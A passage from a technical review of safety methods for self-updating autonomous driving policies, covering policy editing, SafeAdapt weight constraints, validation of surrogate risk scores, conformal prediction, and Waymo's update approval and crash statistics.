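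| Result | Original policy | Edited policy | Retrained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe scenarios repaired | – | 117 of 244 | 111 of 244 |
| Safe scenarios made unsafe | – | 13 of 1,464 | 593 of 1,464 |
| Unsafe scenarios in total | 244 | 140 | 726 |

The 48% reduction in safety incidents that the paper reports is based on the 117 repairs and excludes the 13 new failures. With those included, the total fell by 43%, which is still a large gain. On the scenarios that were already safe, average scores for comfort, efficiency and rule compliance changed by less than half a point out of 100.

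The comparison with retraining is less impressive than it looks because the retraining data contained only scenarios in which the original policy drove unsafely. Without examples of ordinary driving, the retrained policy lost much of its earlier ability. Retraining that also replayed ordinary driving would have been a fairer comparison. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) reduced safety-critical collisions by up to 53% with a much simpler method, attaching a guard with explicit rules and no learned parts to a trained driving agent. It used different benchmarks, so the two figures do not show which method is better.

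The tested system also falls short of the theorem's guarantee. With exact sets and deterministic traffic, the car would always recover once the gate opened. In the tests, the gate opened in about 202 of the 244 unsafe scenarios and stayed closed in the other 42. A closed gate changes nothing, so all 117 repairs were among those 202. The other 85 ended in an accident even though the system had classified the car as recoverable. The gate also opened in about 6% of the scenarios that were already safe, including the 13 that became unsafe.

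Neural networks estimate both $F$ and $G$. The network for $F$ learns from simulated drives of limited length, so a drive cut off one second before a crash counts as safe. The gate opens when $F$ is below 0.3 and $G$ is at least 0.1, and it closes when $F$ rises above 0.9. In the theory, any positive $G$ means that recovery is certain, but an estimate of 0.1 from the network could also mean a one-in-ten chance of a quick recovery.

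The theorem's assumption that the dynamics are deterministic is even stronger. It implies that the present state and the car's action fully determine what every other road user does next, but a driver waiting at a side road may pull out or stay put in what looks like the same situation.

In one test scenario, for example, the car slowed for a red light while a vehicle waited at the side, and under the original policy the two collided. The edited policy intervened three times, each for less than a second, and the car sped up from 7.3 to 8.2 m/s and passed with 0.53 metres to spare. Without either of the first two interventions, the cars collided. But the other vehicle followed its recorded path whatever the car did, and a real driver might have reacted to the acceleration. Speeding up towards a red light is also a questionable way to recover. The method's definition of safety covers only collisions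 and road departures, so even running the light would count as safe.

### Confining the network's weights

*SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applies the idea of a safe set to the weights of the policy's network. Its method finds a region of weights in which every policy is safe on an old task, then keeps all later training in that region. The developer does not need to test each candidate policy for safety on the old task. The risk of a wrong approval also does not grow with the number of updates, whereas it does grow with repeated statistical tests.

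SafeAdapt starts with a function that labels an action unsafe if it could lead to an unsafe state at the next step. It uses this function to list every state that has at least one unsafe action, along with that state's safe actions.

It then looks for the largest box around the current weights in which every network scores a safe action highest in every listed state. It checks a box by calculating the range of possible outputs. Suppose a small network scores braking at $3w_1$ and accelerating at $2w_2$, both weights are 1, and only braking is safe. If each weight may change by up to 0.1, braking scores at least 2.7 and accelerating at most 2.2, so every network in the box brakes. If each may change by up to 0.2, both scores can be 2.4 and the guarantee fails.

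SafeAdapt's actual test requires the safe actions in every listed state to have a combined probability above $M/(M+1)$, where $M$ is the largest number of safe actions in any listed state. With two safe actions and one unsafe one, the threshold is two thirds. Above it, at least one safe action has a probability over one third and the unsafe action has a probability under one third, so the most likely action is safe. A lower threshold would not guarantee this. If the safe actions had probabilities of 38% and 23% and the unsafe one had 39%, the safe actions would total 61%, but the policy would choose the unsafe one.

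Training on the new task can then use any gradient-based algorithm, here PPO. After each update, SafeAdapt moves every weight that has left the box back to the nearest edge. In the small example, if an update changes $w_2$ from 1 to 1.5, SafeAdapt resets it to 1.1.

### From grid worlds to roads

The main test was Frozen Lake, a grid on which an agent walks to a goal without falling into holes. The agent learned one lake, then trained on another with the holes in different places. The comparison included elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to weights that were important for the old task but sets no hard limit. These are averages over ten training runs:

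| Grid | Measure | PPO alone | PPO with EWC | SafeAdapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | Old lake: safe choice in dangerous states | 88% | 94% | 100% |
| | Old lake: walks without a fall | 10% | 60% | 100% |
| | New lake: success | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 × 8 | Old lake: safe choice in dangerous states | 49% | 79% | 100% |
| | Old lake: walks without a fall | 0% | 12% | 100% |
| | New lake: success | 100% | 100% | 88% |

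SafeAdapt's guarantee held, but it learned less well on the larger grid. On the small grid, PPO alone still chose a safe action in 88% of the dangerous states but completed only 10% of its walks without a fall, so a few bad choices along the usual route can cause a fall on nearly every walk.

An agent can remain safe on the old task but perform it less well. In a second game, where the agent collects apples and avoids poisoned ones, SafeAdapt's policy stayed safe on the old layout, but its reward there fell from 1.96 to 0.91, the same as with PPO alone. The guarantee also does not cover the new task, so a certificate for summer roads would not apply to icy ones.

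Driving would also break some of the method's assumptions. SafeAdapt requires a finite list of states, but Hu and colleagues' state contains 21 numbers, and dividing each into just ten ranges gives 10²¹ combinations. SafeAdapt assumes that the agent always takes its most likely action, so the guarantee does not cover exploration on the road.

Labels that look only one step ahead are also inadequate for driving, because a car has momentum. They are sufficient on the grid, where an agent can avoid a hole by moving elsewhere at the last step. But a car 15 metres from an obstacle at 12 m/s cannot hit it in the next tenth of a second, so every action would be labelled safe even though the car can no longer stop in time. The labels would have to come from a set like the one in the braking example. Anisimov and colleagues suggest deriving them from a shield as future work.

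In a deep network, the safe box may also be so narrow that the early layers can hardly change. SafeAdapt takes its search for the largest safe box from *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025). Both calculate output ranges with an older method, interval bound propagation, which treats intermediate values as if they could vary independently. If $x$ lies between −1 and 1, then $x - x$ is always 0, but subtracting the two ranges separately gives anything from −2 to 2. Such errors build up from layer to layer, which can narrow the box. When Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested a larger image-recognition network, they updated only its final layer after the first task.

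The framework can work with a random sample of cases instead of a complete list, but its guarantee then holds only on average. With 10,000 sampled scenes, Hoeffding's inequality gives an uncertainty of 1.2 percentage points at 95% confidence. Even if the certified policies acted correctly in all 10,000 scenes, the bound would still allow an error in about one scene in 80.

### What each guarantee takes for granted

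The three approaches restrict different things, so they rely on different assumptions and leave different parts of the policy free to improve.

| | Guard on actions | Recoverability policy editing | SafeAdapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other road users | Stay within assumed limits | Behave predictably, or cause only recoverable disturbances | Behave as the safety labels assume |
| The vehicle | Brakes and steers at least as well as its model | Responds as it did in training | Can carry out the actions labelled safe |
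| Free to improve | The whole policy | Actions in recoverable states | All weights, within the box |

With a guard, designers can state most precisely what they assume about other road users. Pek and colleagues assume that these road users may do anything traffic rules permit, and call the resulting guarantee "legal safety", meaning that the automated car never causes an accident. *SanDRA* (2025) gives a similar guarantee for a driving planner based on a language model. Both guarantees depend on others following the assumed rules, so they don't cover a driver who runs a red light.

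The vehicle model matters just as much. Suppose the guard in the braking example assumes a deceleration of 4 m/s², but the road is wet and the car can only decelerate at 3 m/s². Starting 20 metres from the obstacle, the guard again lets the car coast for one step and then brakes fully, but now the car hits the obstacle at 5.6 m/s. Assuming 3 m/s² from the start would have prevented the collision, but the car would also brake earlier on dry roads.

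All three approaches also depend on perception. If the sensors overestimate the distance to the obstacle by two metres, the same guard on a dry road plans to stop 0.8 metres short of it but hits it at 3.1 m/s. A guard can allow for a known range of measurement error, or for a road user hidden behind a parked van. Like a fallback gate, though, it cannot protect people in plain view whom the sensors miss.

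The guard has a practical advantage for a system that keeps changing its policy because its safe set depends on the car and the traffic, and so remains valid after every update. Guan and Li's sets are specific to one frozen policy, so retraining that policy would require estimating the sets and learning the correction again. SafeAdapt allows any number of updates within its box, but updates beyond it require a new certificate.

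## Whether risk scores predict real crashes

Because crashes are rare, many guards and gates estimate danger with a surrogate safety measure, a risk score based on near misses or vehicle motion instead of crashes. Such a score is valid if it rises before real crashes and stays low in harmless traffic. If it does neither, a gate can work as designed and still approve a dangerous policy.

### Four hand-written measures

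Time to collision is the time until two road users would collide if both kept their present speed and path. For a car at speed $v$, a vehicle ahead at speed $u$ and a gap $D$ between them, it is

$$\text{TTC} = \frac{D}{v-u},$$

and it exists only while the car is closing in. *AgentDrive* (2026), a benchmark of simulated driving scenarios, treats anything under one second as a near miss and anything under half a second as unsafe.

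Required deceleration is the braking that just avoids contact if the vehicle ahead holds its speed:

$$a_{\text{req}} = \frac{(v-u)^2}{2D} = \frac{v-u}{2\,\text{TTC}}$$

The second form shows that the two measures can disagree. At a time to collision of two seconds, a car closing at 2 m/s has to brake at only 0.5 m/s², while one closing at 20 m/s has to brake at 5 m/s².

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, allows for sudden braking by the vehicle ahead. Its minimum distance is

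$$d_{\min} = v\rho + \tfrac12 a\rho^2 + \frac{(v+a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{u^2}{2b_{\max}},$$

or zero if the result is negative. The car may accelerate at $a$ during its response time ρ and then brakes at $b_{\min}$ or harder, while the vehicle ahead brakes at up to $b_{\max}$.

A risk field adds up the danger from every road user, which decreases with distance. A simple version is $R=\sum_i k_i e^{-d_i/L}$, where $d_i$ is the distance to road user $i$, $k_i$ is a weight and $L$ sets how far the danger reaches. More elaborate fields also account for speed and direction.

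The table applies all four to a car travelling at 20 m/s. For RSS, the response time is one second, $a$ is 2 m/s², $b_{\min}$ is 4 m/s² and $b_{\max}$ is 8 m/s². For the risk field, $k$ is 1 and $L$ is 20 m.

| Measure | Approaching: 40 m behind a car at 10 m/s | Tailgating: 10 m behind a car at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 4 s | none, because the gap is constant |
| Required deceleration | 1.25 m/s² | 0 |
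| RSS minimum distance | 75 m (the car has 53% of it) | 57 m (the car has 18% of it) |
| Risk field | 0.14 | 0.61 |

Time to collision and required deceleration rank the approach as more dangerous than tailgating, which they score as no danger. RSS and the risk field rank tailgating as more dangerous. If the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s², it stops in 25 m, so the tailgating car, 10 m behind, has 35 m of road. Even if its driver reacts in one second and brakes just as hard, it needs 45 m. But drivers often tailgate for miles without a crash, so a score that treats every such moment as an emergency would raise many false alarms. Which ranking is more useful depends on how often the car ahead actually brakes, so the formulas alone can't determine it.

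Time to collision can also give false alarms when a driver is already taking evasive action, and it can miss hazards that don't yet show in anyone's motion, according to *HERMES* (2026), which predicts conflicts at signal-controlled intersections. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (Salah, Li and Wang, 2026), a review of roadside safety measurement, concludes that no single measure is valid everywhere. The one-dimensional formula for time to collision suits vehicles in line, but crossing paths need a two-dimensional version. Another common measure, post-encroachment time, is the interval between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it. It suits crossing pedestrians and cyclists, but it is known only after the encounter, too late for a safety guard to use.

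### What learned scores learn from

A learned score uses a network instead of a formula, so its meaning depends on the training data. Crashes and near-crashes are the most direct source, but there are few of them, and nobody knows the true risk at each moment of a recording. In *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) train on pairs of moments, so they don't need to label each moment with its true risk. Most of the team is at Tongji University, but it is not the group that developed the 2024 algorithm.

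Their method builds pairs in three ways. A moment just before an impact ranks above an earlier moment in the same recording. Any moment from a crash or near-crash ranks above any moment from an uneventful drive. And if the researchers take a real moment and shrink the gap or raise the closing speed, the altered version ranks above the original. If the network gives two moments the scores $R_1$ and $R_2$, the model's probability that the first is more dangerous is

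$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)}}.$$

Scores of 3 and 1 give a probability of 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the known orderings as probable as possible, and ties the scores of moments around the impact to a fixed high value.

Data from ordinary driving is far more plentiful than crash data. In *Learning Collision Risk from Naturalistic Driving with Generalised Surrogate Safety Measures*, Jiao, Calvert and colleagues (2025) train their measure, GSSM, without any crash or risk labels. A network learns how much space road users normally leave each other in a given context, and the score rises as the actual spacing becomes abnormally small. Suppose the normal spacing in some context follows a lognormal distribution with a median of 20 m and a standard deviation of 0.4 on the log scale. At 10 m, the car is closer than in about 96% of normal encounters, so the score is about 0.96.

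The weakness of scoring risk by how unusual a situation is, as Li and colleagues point out, is that unusual does not mean dangerous. A rare but harmless arrangement of vehicles can get a high score, and a dangerous habit can get a low one if it is common. For example, if a score is trained on a road where most drivers tailgate, tailgating will get a low score.

Human ratings are a third possible source. Lu and colleagues cite a model of how drivers differ in their perception of risk. A score trained on such ratings would reflect how dangerous a situation feels, which could be useful for reassuring passengers. It would also miss hazards that people overlook, such as one hidden behind a parked van.

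Simulated outcomes are a fourth source of evidence. *PRISMA* (2023) uses simulations to derive measures that give the probability of a crash in the near future. A simulator can produce as many crashes as a developer wants, but they may differ from real crashes.

### Detection, false alarms and warning time

Researchers usually test a risk score as if it were a collision warning. They choose a threshold, compute the score on recorded drives, and count the dangerous events in which it crossed the threshold in time. Recall is the share of dangerous events detected, and precision is the share of warnings that were correct. A lower threshold detects more events but also raises more false alarms, so a detection rate is hard to interpret without the false alarm rate.

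Jiao and colleagues tested GSSM on 110 crashes and 2,481 near-crashes that they had reconstructed from SHRP2, a large American study of everyday driving. A basic version that used only the vehicles' current motion had an average precision of about 0.9 across all detection rates, and its median warning came 2.6 seconds before the potential collision. It did better than the hand-written measures it was compared with. A later version of the work appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as *Learning collision risk proactively from naturalistic driving data at scale* (2026).

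This is much stronger evidence than a few pictures of plausible scores, but near-crashes make up 96% of the sample. In a near-crash, somebody braked or swerved in time, and researchers often find such events by searching the recordings for hard braking and swerving. A score could be good at detecting near-crashes and worse at detecting crashes in which nobody reacted. A majority vote over the results of the measures under test also determined which road user each conflict involved, so the reference answers depend partly on the methods being compared.

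Li and colleagues compared their own risk score with GSSM and three hand-written measures. They trained their score on the 100-Car study, which followed 100 cars for about two million miles. Their processed data contain 180 dangerous recordings and 129 safe ones. They tested first on 100-Car recordings held back from training, then on SHRP2 crashes. "Safe without alarm" is the share of safe recordings with no false alarm, averaged over thresholds that detect 90 to 100% of the dangerous ones.

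| Score | 100-Car: safe without alarm | 100-Car: warning time | SHRP2: safe without alarm | SHRP2: warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional time to collision | 80% | 3.3 s | 52% | 1.8 s |
| Time advantage (margin between two road users at the same point) | 84% | 2.9 s | 44% | 0.8 s |
| Emergency index (evasive braking needed) | 84% | 3.5 s | 45% | 2.1 s |
| GSSM | 83% | 3.5 s | 77% | 2.6 s |
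| Comparison-based score | 97% | 4.3 s | 86% | 6.0 s |

On the 100-Car data, the hand-written measures did about as well as GSSM. On SHRP2, they raised false alarms in roughly half of the safe recordings, while both learned scores did much better. The two learned scores are closer than they appear in the table, since each reached a best precision of 93.7% on SHRP2 at a detection rate of at least 90%.

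Each warning time comes from whichever threshold gave the longest average warning with at least 90% precision, and it covers only the events detected at that threshold. A score can therefore have a long warning time while missing many crashes. The dangerous 100-Car recordings start at least 4.5 seconds before impact, and the comparison-based score gave 4.3 seconds of warning on average. If most recordings start not much earlier than 4.5 seconds before impact, the score often crossed its threshold almost as soon as the recording began. It may have learned to recognise the kind of traffic in which crashes happen, rather than the moment when a crash becomes likely.

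The safe recordings were also easy to classify. Li and colleagues excluded any with braking or acceleration above 1.5 m/s² to keep hidden hazards out of the safe set. This is sensible for training, but it also removes harmless hard braking, which is probably a major cause of false alarms on the road.

When danger is rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make most warnings false. On the 100-Car data, the comparison-based score detected 90% of the dangerous recordings with 99.4% precision, which corresponds to about one false alarm in the 129 safe recordings. If one ten-second stretch in 10,000 on a real road were dangerous, then over 10,000 stretches the score would detect 0.9 dangerous ones on average and raise about 78 false alarms. Only about 1% of its warnings would be correct. That could be acceptable for a guard that tightens a limit slightly, but not for one that brakes hard.

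The study also trained the score on simulated pairs alone. This version got about 20% on the "safe without alarm" measure, compared with about 91% for training on the time order within real dangerous recordings. The paper describes the 20% as near chance, although random guessing would get 5% by its formula. Adding simulated pairs to a small set of real ones raised the result from 71% to about 84%, but adding them to a larger set made almost no difference.

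A measure can also be valid for one purpose but not another. *From Lagging to Leading* (2026) examines whether counts of hard braking indicate the crash risk of a stretch of road. A road where drivers often brake hard may well have more crashes, but any one hard stop may have prevented a crash. If an update gate counted hard stops as failures, it could favour a policy that brakes too late.

### Combining frequency with simulated harm

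None of these scores gives the number of people a driving system is likely to injure. de Gelder, Elrofai and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Quantification for Automated Driving Systems in Real-World Driving Scenarios*, estimate that number directly. Their method divides driving into scenario categories, such as another vehicle cutting in, and calculates for each category $C$

$$\text{Risk}(C) = \mathbb{E}[n_C]\times \mathbb{E}[P(\text{injury})].$$

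A scenario's risk is the number of times it occurs per hour, counted in recorded traffic, multiplied by the average probability of a moderate or worse injury each time, estimated in simulation. If a car meets two cut-ins an hour and one in a million causes such an injury, the risk is one injury per 500,000 hours. A developer can compare this figure with crash statistics.

The simulated scenarios are variations on recorded ones. De Gelder and colleagues describe each scenario by a few numbers, such as the speed of the vehicle ahead and how hard it brakes, then fit a probability distribution to the recorded values and draw new values from it. But if one in 100,000 cut-ins ends in a collision, 10,000 random simulations have a 90% chance of containing no collisions.

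The method therefore runs a first batch of scenarios, picks the most critical ones and draws a second batch similar to them. Importance weights then correct for the oversampling. The case study picks the critical scenarios by their lowest time to collision. A poor measure would make the estimate noisier and could waste simulations, but the weights would still keep the estimate correct on average.

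The case study covers a cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead, with a simulated human driver as backup. The three kinds of scenario are a leading vehicle braking, a vehicle cutting in and a slower vehicle ahead. Running the simulations with and without the driver also shows how much of the harm the backup prevents. This estimate depends on the driver model, which reacts after 0.92 seconds on average. A real driver may react more slowly after watching a cruise control work perfectly for an hour.

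The scenario counts are also a problem for a self-evolving system because they come from recordings of other drivers. A policy that leaves large gaps will probably meet more cut-ins than those drivers did, and one that tailgates will meet fewer. A developer would have to check both the simulated injuries and the counts after each update.

### From near misses to crash rates

Extreme value theory can estimate a crash rate from near misses alone, just as it can estimate the height of a once-a-century flood from a few decades of records. An analyst can take the shortest time to collision in each hour of driving, reverse its sign so that larger values mean more danger, and fit a probability distribution to these hourly extremes. A value of zero means a crash, so the distribution's probability of a value at or above zero is the estimated chance of a crash in an hour.

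If the hours are independent and alike, the theory says that the extremes of long enough blocks approximately follow the generalised extreme value distribution:

$$P(M\le z)=\exp\left\{-\left[1+\xi\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}\right]^{-1/\xi}\right\}$$

Here $M$ is the worst value in the hour, μ is its typical level, σ is its spread and ξ is the shape of the tail. Suppose μ is −2 seconds and σ is 0.4 seconds. The crash probability then depends heavily on the shape:

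| Shape ξ | Estimated crash probability per hour |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 149 |
| −0.1 | 1 in 1,024 |
| −0.2 | zero |

All three curves have the same typical level and spread, and differ mainly in the far tail, where there is little or no data. An analyst with a few hundred hours of near misses may not be able to tell them apart.

*Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) applies hierarchical models to sensor data from Waymo's vehicles, using data from other places to improve estimates for places with few near misses. *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* (2025) fits such a distribution along a whole road corridor and lets its parameters vary between groups of sites. These models reduce the random error, but extrapolating from near misses to crashes still assumes that the two differ only in severity.

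A safety guard can make that assumption false. If the guard brakes whenever the time to collision falls towards two seconds, the recordings will contain almost nothing below two seconds. The fitted curve may then predict no crashes, even though the car can still hit road users that its sensors miss.

### Calibration

A score is calibrated if its values can be read as probabilities, so that about 1% of the moments with a score of 1% are followed by a crash. Calibration is a stronger requirement than ranking moments correctly. The comparison-based score gives only a ranking, so a moment that scores 4 is not necessarily twice as dangerous as one that scores 2. A ranking is enough to decide which of two scenes deserves more caution, but an update gate that weighs a small gain in speed against a small rise in risk needs actual probabilities, as does SAGE's fear score.

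A risk score's calibration depends on who was driving when the data was recorded. Suppose human drivers crashed in 10 of 1,000 recorded moments with a certain score. The calibrated risk is 1%, but in many of the other 990 moments there was no crash because somebody braked. If a new policy crashes in 50 of 1,000 such moments, its risk at the same score is 5%.

The crash rate at a given score also depends on the mix of situations. Suppose cut-ins and blind junctions get the same score, but cut-ins lead to a crash 0.5% of the time and blind junctions 2%. If two thirds of the recorded moments with that score were cut-ins and the rest were blind junctions, the average crash rate is 1%. A new policy might prefer a shorter route with more junctions, so that blind junctions make up 90% of these moments. The crash rate at the same score would then be 1.85%, even if the new policy handled each situation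 as well as the old one.

Training a policy against a risk score can also make its driving more dangerous while improving its score. For example, a policy that loses reward whenever its time to collision is short can learn to match the speed of the car ahead, which keeps the time to collision high even if the policy follows ten metres behind.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses past prediction errors to set a safety margin that holds with at least a chosen probability. Suppose a car predicts where a pedestrian will walk, and the developer has 99 recorded encounters not used to train the predictor. For each, the developer measures the error as the largest distance between the predicted and actual paths. If the 90th smallest error is 1.2 metres, a margin of 1.2 metres around the next prediction will contain the pedestrian's whole path with a probability of at least 90%.

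This works for any distribution of errors and any predictor, though a poor predictor produces a wide margin. The new encounter's error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest.

To limit the chance of error to one in $k$, the method requires at least $k-1$ recorded encounters, so a one-in-a-million chance requires at least 999,999. The encounters must also be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Encounters recorded under one policy generally aren't exchangeable with a new encounter under another, because people react to how a car drives.

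Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, show how badly this can go. In their simulation, a car repeatedly updates its plan near a pedestrian who moves away from it, and the predictor deliberately ignores that reaction. The target was 90%. With a margin based on data from before the updates, the share of pedestrian paths that stayed inside it fell to nearly zero. Measuring the errors again in each round, with 1,000 runs per round, didn't prevent this at first, because each new margin described the pedestrian's reaction to the previous plan. Coverage recovered only once the margin, and with it the plan, had stopped changing much. (A path outside the margin is a failed prediction, which need not be a collision.)

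Their repair widens the margin before each update:

$$r_{\text{new}} = q_{\text{old}} + \beta\,\lVert \pi_{\text{new}}-\pi_{\text{old}}\rVert$$

Here $q_{\text{old}}$ is the margin measured under the old policy, the last factor is the size of the policy change, and β is the most the pedestrian's path can shift per unit of change. If the old margin is 0.6 metres, β is 0.2 and the car's speed changes by at most 0.5 m/s at any step, the new margin is 0.7 metres. Updating the margin this way kept coverage at its target while the margin shrank from a cautious starting value to about 0.78 metres.

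The repair depends on how accurate β is. A driver waiting at a junction may stay put if the car approaches at 10 m/s but pull out if it approaches at 9.5 m/s, so a small change in policy can move the other vehicle by many metres. The policy in the pedestrian test was also a fixed series of control inputs, which makes the size of a change easy to calculate. For a neural network that reacts to traffic, a developer would need to limit the change in every situation the car might meet.

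How much a policy update matters depends on how much other road users react to it. In a second simulation by Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, a drone flew among five others that had learned to avoid collisions. The other drones behaved almost the same way when the first drone's policy changed, and no collisions occurred with any method, including those without the repair.

Other repairs give weaker guarantees. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny, 2025) recalibrates repeatedly and gives conditions under which the process converges. In simulations with two or three interacting agents, its method raised success rates by up to 9.6% over other conformal methods. According to *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), some iterative methods guarantee convergence but not coverage after each update, and a method that adapts while it runs guarantees only the long-run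 average error rate. A car could therefore be wrong far too often just after an update and still meet that average later.

### How to test the planning-time score

The Tongji risk score is trained on simulation to reproduce a simulated agent's planning time. Yang and colleagues report no comparison of the score with crashes, near-crashes or human judgements of risk.

The paper defines risk as depending on the driver as well as the traffic, because the same scene can be safe for a skilled driver and dangerous for a novice. But the risk score comes from an agent that had finished its training, and the guard applies it to a policy that starts as a novice. The paper argues that the two will have similar abilities once both have finished learning. This argument does not cover the period before then, when the policy most needs a guard.

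A first test could use the reconstructed SHRP2 events. A developer would compute the score at every moment of the recorded crashes, near-crashes and ordinary drives, which should include harmless hard braking. The alarm threshold should come from a different dataset, such as the 100-Car recordings. Using that single threshold, the developer should report the share of crashes detected, the false alarms per hour and the warning time, alongside the same figures for time to collision, required deceleration and GSSM.

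The sample size limits what such a test can show. With 110 crashes, a measured detection rate of 90% has a margin of error of nearly six percentage points. Showing with 95% confidence that false alarms occur less than once in 100 hours would require about 300 hours of ordinary driving without a false alarm.

The claim that the score models human risk perception needs a separate test. Drivers could watch pairs of short clips and say which is more dangerous, since comparing two scenes is easier than putting a number on one. If the score matches their choices only about half the time, it is no better than chance. The clips should include empty roads, where a short planning time need not mean danger.

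A score that passes both tests could still fail in an update gate, because the gate compares whole policies rather than individual moments. To check this, a developer could save 20 versions of the policy during training, run each in a simulator with the guard switched off, and see whether versions with higher average scores crash more often. The 20 should include both early and late versions, because once a policy has learned to keep its score low, its remaining crashes may happen in situations that the score does not rate as risky.

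## Crash records, recalls and approval of software updates in deployed fleets

Robotaxis already carry passengers without a driver, and their operators regularly change the driving software, but none of these cars appears to change its own policy on the road. Waymo, the Alphabet company that publishes the most about its methods, evaluates every candidate version before installing it. In its recall filings with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, Waymo identifies software by the date of its "driverless software release". For *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), it relied partly on the software installed on each vehicle to identify the 3,067 that had a fault. This would have been much harder if every car had been rewriting its own policy.

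Tesla also sends its driver-assistance software to customers' cars in numbered releases. No operator seems to have described a commercial fleet that learns while it drives, though companies that publish little could be doing something different. The evidence from deployed fleets is therefore about central updates.

### How Waymo releases a new version

At Waymo, people decide whether to release a software update. Engineers test each release candidate with methods that cover the vehicle's architecture, driving behaviour and operations, and they compare the results with acceptance criteria. For collision avoidance, the standard is a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the conflict. This is stricter than a standard based on average human driving, which includes people who are drunk or looking at a phone.

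Simulation lets Waymo test situations that are too rare or dangerous to test on the road. In one study, the company reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the driver who had to respond. The second figure is more informative, because a car that keeps to the speed limit and stops at red lights will avoid many crashes in the initiating role by not starting them.

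A candidate also has to satisfy Waymo's approval guidelines, which support the readiness review that Favarò and colleagues describe. The company maintains a separate safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the remaining risk is not unreasonable, and uses it to check whether the approval process is adequate. Waymo's public safety page doesn't give the pass marks, so outsiders can't tell how much worse a candidate may be on one measure and still pass.

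Waymo releases approved software to its cars in stages. The release dated 20 August 2025, for example, was not in broad use until mid-September. Waymo then monitors the fleet for problems. A Field Safety Committee can restrict where the cars drive or order a hotfix (an urgent update outside the normal schedule). A Safety Board decides whether to conduct a recall.

### The crash record up to mid-2026

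By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Most of those miles were in Phoenix (92 million), the San Francisco Bay Area (82 million) and Los Angeles (67 million), with the rest in Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes with those that human drivers would have had over the same distance.

The human benchmark comes from police-reported crashes and mileage data for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, because crash rates differ a lot within a city. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police.

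The crash counts in the table are calculated from Waymo's published reductions. The 95% intervals come from an exact Poisson calculation that treats crashes as independent events and the human crash rate as known.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
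| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

These differences are far too large to be due to chance, and they vary by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with about 404 expected for human drivers. For front-to-rear crashes, the figures were 88 and 169. The count includes every crash regardless of fault, and better driving does less to prevent a car from being hit from behind.

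The main criticism is that Waymo conducted the comparison itself. The company uses federally required crash reports and publishes the underlying data so that others can repeat the calculation. The peer-reviewed study *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) used the same methods on the first 56.7 million miles.

In an outside check, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) examined 736 public-road crashes involving automated vehicles and judged that 22% were likely to be serious enough to report to the police. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, IIHS estimated that Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% lower than that of human drivers, over about 50 million driverless miles. The estimate is based on 64 crashes, so the 95% interval is roughly 59% to 75%. This reduction is smaller than those in Waymo's headline results,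 but the findings may still be consistent because the IIHS estimate includes minor crashes that Waymo's headline outcomes leave out.

The injury comparison corrects for underreporting by human drivers using a national estimate of 32%, which may not suit these cities. Without any correction, the reduction would still be about 74%. The result also depends on the benchmark, because human drivers as a whole include drunk drivers and people in old cars. A sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat. Waymo cites an insurance study of 25 million miles in which its cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than newer human-driven vehicles, one of the study's benchmarks.

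Other gaps in the comparison are harder to close. It covers only surface streets, in cities with hardly any snow, and does not adjust for the time of day. It also excludes crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo vehicle, because police data do not count untouched vehicles either. For example, if a robotaxi stops abruptly and two other cars collide while avoiding it, the crash does not appear in the table.

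Waymo does not yet report deaths separately because it has too few miles for a meaningful comparison. Its total mileage is close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for a fleet with no deaths, but their figure applies to a single driving system, and Waymo accumulated its miles with many versions of its software.

### Why a good record says little about the latest update

A long crash record mostly covers software that the cars no longer use. Suppose a new release doubles the rate of injury crashes and stays in use for 12 million miles. At Waymo's current rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, it would cause about eight extra crashes. The total would rise from 183 to 191, and the reduction compared with human drivers would fall from 82.1% to 81.3%, so the headline figure would barely reflect the doubled crash rate.

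Waymo acknowledges that it pools crash data across software releases and reasonably explains that smaller samples have less statistical power. It adds that grouping versions, or even manufacturers, is common in vehicle safety research. Pooling is suitable for assessing whether the technology has reduced crashes so far, but not for an update gate, which has to compare one version with another.

The pooled figures could still improve while the software gets worse. The human benchmark adjusts for where the cars drive, but if the company moved more of its driving to quiet hours, its crash rate would probably fall for a reason unrelated to the policy.

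### How many crashes it takes to notice a decline

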